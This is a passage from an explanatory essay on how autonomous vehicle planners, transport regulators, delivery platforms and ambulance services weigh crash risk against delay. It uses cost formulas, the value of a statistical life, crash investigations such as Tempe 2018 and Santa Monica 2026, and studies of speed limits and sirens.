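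| Share of remaining deaths in true dilemmas | Cars prevent 10% of deaths | Cars prevent 50% | Cars prevent 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78 days | 9 days | 1 day |
| 1% | 2 years | 87 days | 10 days |
| 10% | 12.6 years | 2.2 years | 97 days |

The rule can offset a long delay only if the cars are barely safer than people and dilemmas are common (the bottom left of the table). A break-even delay of 12.6 years would require 720 five-against-one choices a year, which seems very unlikely. With the earlier guess of 11 such choices a year, and cars that prevent half of all road deaths, the break-even delay is 24 days.

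If self-driving cars replaced human drivers steadily over the 30 years, rather than all at once, and the law delayed the whole rollout, the break-even delay in the first example would fall to about four days, because fewer cars would be on the road to benefit from the rule. Even if only one driver in 1,250 refused to switch for the whole 30 years, and the rest switched at once, the extra deaths would cancel the lives saved.

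The same arithmetic can also favour the life-count rule, so the paradox isn't certain. If a city kept self-driving cars off its streets for an extra month because they always protected their passengers, the life-count rule could save more lives by avoiding that delay. The rule itself saves so few lives that almost any public reaction to it would change the number of deaths more. A designer who wants to minimise deaths should therefore choose whichever crash rule people will accept soonest, provided the cars are safer than human drivers.

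*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a related delay. It compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. Waiting in these scenarios at least led to much safer cars, whereas a delay caused by a life-count rule leads to cars that differ only in rare emergencies, so it is harder to justify.

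### Are the cars safer?

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driving without a human at the wheel. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, reports the company's figures for more than 220 million miles. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. There were also 93% fewer pedestrian injuries, 84% fewer cyclist crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who thinks public distrust of the cars is causing deaths, adds that analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions.

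Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question is open. When he wrote in January, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles. Waymo does worse by this measure, which Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper was the most accurate available.

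Two crashes are far too few to support that conclusion, as Raifman accepts. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for an observed count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. Over 127 million miles, that is 0.19 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 1.25 deaths for human drivers. Waymo's rate could therefore be 85% lower than the human rate or four and a half times as high. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars.

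Waymo's head of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that there isn't yet enough mileage to judge fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that it will take about 2 billion miles. Human driving would be expected to result in about 25 deaths over that distance, so a large difference would be easy to detect.

Zipper also questions whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. Most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Remote staff sometimes help the cars, and nobody outside the company knows how often. A software update can make the cars safer or more dangerous overnight, so old miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current version is. Waymo also decides which data to release. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he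 hadn't seen any unbiased, transparent analysis, though he was "quite confident" that the cars would eventually be safer.

Koopman has another explanation for the low injury figures. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the cars to hurt. This is a good objection to the occupant injury figures, but it can't explain the drop in pedestrian injuries, since an empty car hurts a pedestrian just as badly. Overall, the evidence suggests that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they run. We don't yet know whether they kill fewer people, or how they would compare on fast rural roads.

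A safer car may not reduce deaths if it leads to more driving. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%. Crashes then rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If the cars are safer by a share *a*, extra driving cancels the benefit when it reaches *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). That is 25% more driving for cars that are 20% safer, and 100% more for cars that are 50% safer. At that point, delaying the cars causes no extra deaths on balance, and the paradox disappears. If driving increases further, a law that puts people off the cars saves lives both in the dilemmas and by keeping the cars off the road.

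### Buyers and riders

The 2015 surveys asked people how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, but a robotaxi customer buys a single ride. The company owns the car and chooses the software, and the rider may never find out what the software would do in a dilemma. A rider who dislikes the software loses one fare, while the owner of a private car is stuck with it for years. The alternative also differs, because someone who turns down a robotaxi may take an ordinary taxi, whose driver hasn't committed to any rule about whom to hit.

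Surveys about these cars have also been a poor guide to how some people behave. In a 2017 survey that Shariff and colleagues cite, 78% of Americans said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. By January 2026, Zipper reports, many people in San Francisco were willing to pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver. These riders chose to try Waymo, so they don't represent the whole country, but their behavior makes it hard to use a 2015 purchase survey to predict how people will respond to robotaxis.

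The adoption effect still applies to robotaxis, because riders choose a service for each trip and can stop using it within a day. After a widely reported case of a car sacrificing its passenger, a robotaxi company might lose customers faster than a carmaker would. The company also has to keep its permission to operate wherever it runs, and most people there are outside its cars and may care more about the pedestrians than about the passenger.

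Many robotaxi journeys can't produce the surveys' dilemma. Waymo's cars drive half of their miles in California empty, and an empty car can swerve into a wall to save a pedestrian without sacrificing a passenger.

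## How does a self-driving car weigh harm against delay?

A robotaxi trades harm against delay whenever it passes a parked van or follows another car, though it may never have to choose between two victims. It does this even without a rule about lives, because the numbers that make it drive smoothly and arrive on time already determine how much weight it gives to harm relative to delay.

### Choosing the cheapest path

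Companies publish little about their planners, so the clearest account of the steps comes from research. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner in Munich, released its code, and described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; final journal version 2023).

The planner first generates many candidate paths for the car, each a series of positions and speeds. A neural network predicts the most likely path for every other road user, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner compares that spread with each candidate path to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment.

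It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). This depends mainly on how suddenly the collision changes that person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is:

**Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)**

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 40 kg child at 50 km/h, the child's speed changes by 49 km/h and the car's by 1 km/h. A curve fitted to American crash records converts each change in speed into a harm score. The score doesn't depend on age or sex, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately don't decide whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. Multiplying harm by probability gives each person's risk on each path.

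Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exposes someone to more than a fixed maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner uses it only if nothing better is available. Finally it scores the paths on the best available level:

**total cost = risk + discomfort + lost progress**

In ordinary driving, the car picks the path with the lowest total penalty, which includes risk, discomfort and delay. It follows that path for one time step and then chooses again. In an emergency, when no path is valid, it ignores discomfort and delay and only minimises risk.

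A commercial car may not contain a formula like this. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and separate software that checks those paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this check a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands.

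In systems that learn to drive, training sets how much weight the car gives to harm and delay. Waymo trains its software in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a second program, the Critic, grades the driving on safety, legality, smoothness and comfort. If training penalises a jerky stop too heavily compared with a close pass, the car will learn to pass too close.

### The price of a second

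Suppose a car is approaching a parked van that might hide a child. The car has three options. The figures for each are invented, and severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a death.

| Manoeuvre | Probability of a collision | Severity | Expected harm per million passes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 40 km/h | 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Slow to 20 km/h | 1 in 5 million | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3 seconds |
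| Stop, then creep past | 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 seconds |

Let the cost of each option be *w* × expected harm + delay, where *w* is the number of seconds of delay that the designer would accept to prevent one death. Slowing down is cheaper than continuing when:

**w × (0.5 − 0.02) ÷ 1,000,000 > 3**

The car slows down when *w*, the delay its designer would accept to prevent one death, exceeds 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. Above about 467 million seconds, or 15 years, it stops instead. A car whose designer would accept a year of delay therefore slows down, but it would not if the designer would accept only a month.

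Few designers would write *w* into the code. They might instead give the car one penalty point for each second it loses and four for each metre by which it passes closer than 1.5 metres. An engineer could tune these numbers on test rides without thinking about deaths. With these penalties, the car will pass half a metre too close whenever that saves more than two seconds. If crash records later show that passing this close causes one extra death in 10 million passes, the formula has been trading one death for 20 million seconds saved, or about 231 days. Transport departments set a similar rate openly when they adopt a value of a statistical life.

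In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) use a formula that trades harm against delay. They simulated a car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. The car could stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. They scored these four paths from three points of view: a policymaker who wants the car to obey the lane markings, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants to be safe and comfortable. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Other weights changed the order.

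The constants help explain this result. Once the driver's patience runs out, each extra second behind the cyclist reduces the driver's score by 18%. Each metre inside the cyclist's safety distance reduces the cyclist's safety score by the same 18%. The cyclist's score also falls if the car follows for too long, so staying behind loses points twice. Suryana and colleagues cite studies showing that drivers become impatient and cyclists uneasy. Those studies support the shape of the formula, but not treating one metre as equal to one second.

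Wrong priorities can also cause trouble in a working fleet, and may have contributed to the construction-zone incidents that took Waymo's cars off freeways in May 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", giving too much weight to a reasonable goal. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and updated them to give construction zones a higher priority and to slow down near them.

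### Following at a safe distance

Some designers prefer fixed safety requirements to weights. In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum distance *d* that a car must keep from the car in front:

**d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_f)**

The rear car's speed is *v_r* and the front car's is *v_f*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to react and might accelerate at up to *a* in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b_r*, while the front car brakes at no more than *b_f*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

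The table is for two cars travelling at 50 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3 m/s² and *b_f* = 8 m/s². It varies how hard the designers assume their own car will brake. In the last column, every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumed braking (*b_r*) | Minimum distance | Most cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 2,500 |
| 4 m/s² | 25 m | 1,670 |
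| 3 m/s² | 35 m | 1,260 |

On an otherwise empty road, caution causes almost no delay. A car that follows 35 metres behind another instead of 15 arrives 1.4 seconds later. In traffic, people cut into the longer gap, and the car loses about 2.9 seconds each time it drops back to restore it, twice as much as with the shorter gap. The delay is longest when the lane is nearly full. If 1,500 cars an hour arrive at a lane that can carry only 1,260, a queue forms, and a driver who arrives after an hour waits about 11 minutes.

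The formula has no weight for harm, but designers still trade harm against delay when they choose *b_r*. A value of 6 m/s² keeps traffic moving, while 3 m/s² still protects people when the road is wet. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also requires caution where something blocks the view, as the parked van does. Designers must then assume how fast a hidden child might run out, and the faster the assumed speed, the more slowly the car must drive.

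### Who should bear the risk

A planner that minimises total expected harm can still put most of that harm on the same people. Geisslinger and colleagues tried to prevent this by combining four principles in the risk part of their cost function:

**risk cost = w_B (J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M**

*J_B* is the average risk to all road users the car has detected. *J_R* discounts the risk to people who created the danger, though never completely. *J_E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and *J_M* is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The researchers compared the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios and report that favouring a car's passengers can leave weaker road users with higher risks.

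One of the formula's two weaknesses is that it can reward the planner for pointless harm. Suppose there are only two road users, and the planner makes the safer one less safe without helping the other. The average risk rises by half the increase, but the difference between their risks falls by all of it. If *w_E*, the weight on the difference, is more than half of *w_B*, the weight on the average, those two terms together count the change as an improvement.

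The second weakness is that *J_B* averages risk across road users, while the length of a delay doesn't depend on how many people are nearby. On a street with 20 road users, a pedestrian's risk in *J_B* therefore counts only a twentieth as much against delay as it would if she were alone. The limit on acceptable risk and the worst-harm term reduce this problem, but a planner that weighs harm against delay should still add people's risks together instead of averaging them.

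A planner can also rank road users instead of weighting them. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a lexicographic planner, which reduces the collision risk of the highest-ranked road users first and then works down the list. Under a strict ranking, no benefit to a lower group can justify any extra risk to a higher one. In the earlier example of a car passing between a cyclist and a lorry, a planner that ranked cyclists first and could not make the car wait would move it towards the lorry. Cyclist deaths would fall from six to two per billion passes, but total deaths would rise from nine to 13. If the planner also ranked safety strictly above delay, the car would stop at every parked van.

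Li and Okhrin's own program is EthicAR, which stayed behind a cyclist in the tests mentioned earlier. It learns by trial and error to choose a speed and a position in the lane, and other software turns these into a smooth path. It earns rewards *J* for normal driving goals such as efficiency, but must keep its expected risk *D* below a limit *η*. Training looks for the behaviour that maximises:

**J − λ (D − η)**

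Training raises *λ* when the risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below. *λ* weighs harm against delay, as *w* does in the van example, except that the designers choose the limit and training finds the exchange rate. If they limited average harm at the van to 0.1 per million passes, the car would have to slow down on 83% of passes, and *λ* would settle at the same 72 days per death.

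Dangerous moments are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic, so EthicAR's training replays them more often than the rest. In tests on real traffic data, it reduced risk more than the programs Li and Okhrin compared it with, and still drove well. However, its predictions of where pedestrians and cyclists would go were the paths they actually took, with random noise added. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a child who appears without warning.

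*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* adds that two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre. It criticises Geisslinger's planner for missing this, but the criticism is only partly fair. Geisslinger's harm formula does distinguish the child from the car, as the 49 km/h and 1 km/h figures show, but it leaves out what the other person can see. For example, a car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have a clear view of that driver, who can't see the car.

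The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, 547 at a T-junction and the others at merges and on a highway. They ran each scenario seven times. In one run, the car minimised risk only from its own point of view. In three runs it considered only the other road users' points of view, and in the other three it averaged both. Within each set of three, the runs differed in whether they assumed the other road users had low, moderate or high uncertainty about what the car would do.

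Compared with using only the car's own view, averaging reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Considering only the others gave the highest total risk because it put so much on the car. Averaging could also save time. When other drivers could easily predict the car, it merged into a narrow gap instead of waiting for a larger one. The percentages may not apply to real roads, because the other vehicles never reacted to the car and the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand.

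Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that fairness forbids companies from systematically putting their passengers first. In one of his examples, a small car has stopped partly in the path of a self-driving SUV. If the SUV hits it, the small car's passenger will almost certainly die. If the SUV swerves into a wall, its own occupant has a 2% chance of dying and a 30% chance of serious injury. If it crosses to the far side of the road, its occupant will suffer a minor injury at worst, but there is a 70% chance that an oncoming truck will swerve into the small car, and a 90% chance that this will kill both people in it. The expected deaths are about 1 for hitting the car, 0.02 for hitting the wall and 1.26 for crossing the road. An SUV that puts its occupant first would cross the road.

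Berkey expects the first people with self-driving cars to be richer than average, so favouring them would shift danger onto poorer people who still drive themselves. He doesn't really need this argument for his example, because minimising expected deaths also sends the SUV into the wall. Fairness makes a difference when favouring passengers reduces total expected deaths, as when the car between the lorry and the cyclist moves 20 cm towards the cyclist. Berkey also thinks that once one company sells cars that put passengers first, its competitors are probably allowed to do the same. If so, one careless company could release all the others from the duty not to favour passengers.

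### Tempe, 2018

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, used software designed to delay emergency braking. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was going about 44 mph, just below the speed limit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report.

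| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changed to "other", and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It changed back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and a one-second pause began |
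| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0 | The car hit her at about 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had added the pause to keep the car from braking violently when the software detected hazards that weren't there, as it sometimes did. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and the human operator could take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

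When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, if it had reacted and braked as quickly as the car in the earlier example of a child behind a van, it would have hit her at about 24 mph instead of 39. She might still have died, but her chances of survival would have been much better. Braking a few seconds earlier would have avoided the collision completely.

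The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators. Uber later removed the pause. The pause made some sense because false alarms could trigger sudden braking, which can hurt people in the car and cause a rear-end crash. But it relied on the operator to respond during that second, and Uber had no good way to make sure the operator was alert.

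### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl during drop-off near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

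Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give an impact speed.

Waymo's comparison gives the human driver the same starting speed, so it compares only reactions and leaves out the choice of speed, which mattered most. With the same reaction time and braking as in the Tempe calculation, a car needs about 5.1 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, which is roughly how far away the girl was when she appeared. From 15 mph, the car would have stopped in about 4.6 metres without hitting her. From 25 mph, the limit on that stretch of road, it would have hit her at about 20 mph.

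The 15 mph limit beside the school had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per 100 metres. The car was empty, having just dropped off its passenger, so driving slower would have delayed its next customer and any traffic behind it.

Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) lists obeying speed limits among the most effective safety measures. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that this crash would have been much worse at a higher speed. That is true, but the limit is only a maximum, and a line of stopped cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning is a good reason to drive well below it.

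The investigations have focused on this choice. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an inquiry five days after the crash, NHTSA asks whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA also asked Waymo how its cars determine the speed limit in school zones and how the software reached its decisions before the collision, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, gives no probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the NHTSA inquiry that November but reported no outcome.

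The same article describes a clearer case of cars failing to wait for children. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, because most of the violations it has recorded happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

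## How do delivery and transport systems trade lives against time?

A parcel that arrives ten minutes late causes a small financial loss or some annoyance, but a patient can die if an ambulance is ten minutes late. People can also die when blood, or clean water after an earthquake, arrives late. A system that counts only crash deaths treats all these delays the same, so it would send every vehicle as slowly as possible, whether it carried shoes or a man in cardiac arrest. To set an ambulance's speed, the system has to count deaths from delay as well as crash deaths. Ordinary parcels still have to arrive in a reasonable time, so it also needs a rule for how much extra crash risk is acceptable for each minute saved.

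### The price of a life and of an hour

Transport departments calculate an exchange rate between lives and time from two numbers, the value of a statistical life and the value of travel time. Suppose a crash barrier lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and so prevents one death a year on average. If each person would pay $137 for it, the value of a statistical life is the total they would pay, $13.7 million.

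The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The current version took effect in March 2026. The method dates from 2013, and the figure has risen from $9.1 million in 2012 because the department adjusts it for inflation and growth in real incomes.

The department also needs a price for time, partly because safety rules sometimes slow people down, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* points out. It sets that price as a percentage of hourly income. For 2026 grant applications, the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 an hour for each traveller and $13.7 million for each life, both in 2024 dollars. Dividing one by the other gives the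 exchange rate:

**$13,700,000 ÷ $21.80 per hour ≈ 628,000 hours per life**

That is about 72 years, nearly a whole lifetime. At that rate, a car with one passenger would stop and then creep past the parked van in the earlier example.

The rate depends on whose time it is. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $37.20 an hour for trucks and business travel for the same grants. At that price, one life is worth 368,000 hours, or 42 years, so a delivery company using the official figures could accept 1.7 times as much risk to save an hour as a commuter could.

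The federal training material gives the example of a railway crossing where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait an average of two minutes. Improving the track and separating the road from the railway would cost $50 million. Preventing 0.7 deaths a year, valued at $13.7 million each, is worth $9.59 million a year. With 1.52 people in each car, ending the wait is worth $403,155 a year. Over ten years of use, the benefits come to about 1.4 times the cost, and nearly all of them come from preventing deaths.

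Those totals discount future benefits by 7% a year, so a death prevented in 2037 counts for a little over half as much as one prevented in 2028. Discounting makes sense for money, which can earn a return in the meantime. It is harder to justify for deaths, and anyone who wants to count every life equally would object.

Some American regulators have become warier of these calculations. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the illness and death that one of its air-pollution rules would prevent, because it thought the figures conveyed too much certainty. The agency will still estimate how far emissions fall. The uncertainty is real, but when costs have a dollar figure and lives don't, readers can easily assume that the value of the lives is zero.

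### What drivers gained from a higher speed limit

The official rate of 628,000 hours per life makes it possible to judge a speed limit. Suppose ten million cars a year, each carrying one person, drive a 100-mile stretch of rural highway, and 12 people a year die there. A higher limit raises the average speed from 60 to 62.5 mph, which cuts each trip from 100 minutes to 96 and saves about 667,000 hours a year in total. At the official rate, the new limit is worth having only if it causes no more than about one extra death a year, an increase of 9%.

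In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and 40 states did so. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied 21 of them. Speeds rose by only about 2 mph, but the fatality rate rose by roughly 35%. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002), drivers saved 45 million hours and 360 people died, which is 125,000 hours, or about 14 years, saved per death. The result is similar for the invented highway, where a 35% rise means 4.2 extra deaths and 159,000 hours saved per death.

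People slow down where a road is dangerous, so a simple comparison of speeds and deaths can hide the effect of speed. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, found almost no relationship when they tried one, so they looked only at the changes in speed that came from the new limit. To account for other changes at the time, they used comparison groups: urban interstates and other rural main roads, where the limit had to stay the same, and seven states that kept 55 mph.

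At the average wage, 125,000 hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat this as an upper bound on the value the states placed on a life, since a state that valued lives more highly would have kept the old limit. This assumes that legislators knew the risks and voted as a typical driver would have wanted. A National Research Council report had set out the risks in 1984, and none of the states in the study later reversed its decision. But the lack of reversals is weak evidence that drivers accepted the added risk, because they notice a few minutes saved on every trip, while hardly any of them can notice a 35% rise in a very small risk.

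The results for single states are also very imprecise. They run from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could explain. Only three of the 21 were statistically significant, and those three average $2.31 million, compared with $1.14 million for all 21. Ashenfelter and Greenstone conclude that if journals mostly publish significant results, the published values of a life will be too high.

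The economist John Quiggin remarked in *More research on speeding and road deaths* (2004) that the speed-limit figures for the value of a life were lower than most estimates from dangerous jobs, surveys and medical spending. At today's official values, a higher limit would need to save five times as many hours per life lost as drivers gained in 1987. If the department doubled its value for an hour, it would still need to save two and a half times as many. Either the 65 mph limit saved too little time to justify the deaths, or the official value of a life is well above the value implied by Americans' choices, and probably both are partly true.

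A life-count rule would have ruled out the higher limit, however much time it saved. It would also have favoured 45 mph over 55, and 35 over 45, at least until travellers started switching to something more dangerous.

### Delivery deadlines

A company that promises delivery by a certain time also trades risk against speed, usually without putting a price on the risk.

Domino's used to promise pizza delivery within 30 minutes. At first a late pizza was free, and later the customer got $3 off. In December 1993 a jury in St. Louis awarded about $79 million to a woman hit by a Domino's driver who had run a red light, and the company dropped the guarantee within days. It said the public wrongly believed the guarantee was unsafe.

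By the federal values, a promise of this kind gave the restaurant too strong a reason to avoid being late. If a pizza is two minutes late, the customer loses about 73 cents' worth of time. At $13.7 million per life, saving those two minutes justifies an added risk of death of at most 1 in 19 million. The restaurant, however, loses $3, and to avoid that it would be worth adding a risk of 1 in 4.6 million, about four times as much. The restaurant also owes the full $3 as soon as the pizza is late. If it blames drivers for refunds, the pressure to hurry is greatest on a driver who is on course to arrive after 31 minutes, because running one red light would be enough to avoid the refund. A driver on course for 45 minutes has no such reason to hurry.

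Indian companies such as Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy went further and promised groceries in ten minutes. Delivery workers went on strike in December 2025, and Blinkit removed the promise from its advertising in January 2026, after the labour minister pressed the companies to drop it. The industry's defence is that the speed comes from having small warehouses close to customers, not from fast riding. This is partly convincing, because a rider with eight minutes to travel 2 km needs to average only 15 km/h. But if packing the order takes four minutes longer than planned, she has to average 30 km/h through city traffic. Removing the slogan won't help her much if she still earns more by making up the delay.

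Delivery platforms in China use software to set a time limit for each order, and for years riders lost pay when they missed it. Chinese journalists reported in 2020 that the limits kept shrinking, partly because the software learned from riders who had met deadlines by breaking traffic rules, such as by riding the wrong way up a street. In 2021, seven government agencies told the platforms to relax the limits and stop using the strictest achievable times as their standard. Meituan, the largest platform, said in 2025 that it would stop deducting pay for lateness by the end of that year.

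The number of injuries these deadlines cause is hard to estimate. Police in Shanghai counted 76 crashes involving food delivery that killed or injured someone in the first half of 2017. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of deliveries, and the count doesn't separate the effect of deadlines from that of payment per delivery, which also rewards speed. A better test would compare crashes per kilometre before and after a platform relaxed its time limits while keeping pay the same.

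Deadlines are a clear case of a known rule changing what people do. A shorter deadline adds danger because of how riders respond to it. A routing program that scored each trip by its length and the average crash rate on each road would leave out that added danger.

### Ambulance sirens

Ambulance crews have a better reason to hurry. Lights and sirens help them get through traffic but also seem to make a crash more likely. Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues (2018), in *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk*, examined 19 million American emergency responses from 2016 and the hospital trips that followed.

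| Part of the journey | Crashes per 100,000 without lights and sirens | Crashes per 100,000 with them | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the patient | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| To the hospital | 7.0 | 17.1 | 2.9 |

The last column compares the odds of a crash with and without lights and sirens, after allowing for factors such as the type of ambulance service, the location and the time of day. On the way to hospital, lights and sirens were associated with about one more crash for every 10,000 patients. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that this part of the journey may be riskier because the driver is usually alone in the front and may drive faster when the patient is very sick.

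The data could understate or overstate the added risk of using sirens. They include only crashes that delayed the ambulance, don't record how serious those crashes were, and leave out the "wake effect", in which other vehicles crash with each other after an ambulance has disrupted traffic. The researchers also couldn't adjust for weather, traffic or distance, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with sirens. *Driving the ambulance*, a review of research on the job, cites one study that found no added risk.

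Using a siren makes an ambulance more likely to crash, but it saves about one to three minutes, which matters a great deal for some patients. *Prehospital Care Post-Road-Crash* cites a Spanish study of more than 1,400 road accidents, in which help arriving ten minutes sooner was associated with a one-third lower probability of death. If the faster response caused the whole difference, and each minute reduced the risk by the same proportion, arriving two minutes sooner would lower the risk by about 8%. Among 100,000 crash victims who each had a 5% chance of dying, that would save about 390 lives. Using sirens to reach them would add between one and three ambulance crashes. Even if each of those crashes killed somebody, sirens would save more than a hundred times as many people as they killed.

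For a patient with a broken wrist, arriving the same two minutes sooner saves no lives, so any extra crash only does harm. Many calls are probably more like this one. JournalFeed's *Lights and Sirens* summarises a study in which crews used lights and sirens on 85.8% of responses but gave a potentially life-saving treatment on only 6.9%, even with a generous definition of "life-saving". A dispatcher who hears only a frightened caller often can't tell which patients will need such treatment.

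*Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*, which reviewed 115 studies, found little evidence that faster help improves survival except in cardiac arrest and trauma. The effect is hard to measure because dispatchers send the fastest help to the sickest people, who are more likely to die anyway, so speed can look useless or even harmful. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* cites an estimate that, for some strokes, each minute saved before doctors remove the clot gives the patient about another week of independent life. The study itself found that patients who arrived with lights and sirens got a brain scan sooner but weren't treated sooner. However, it measured times from arrival at the hospital, so it didn't count any minutes the siren had saved on the road.

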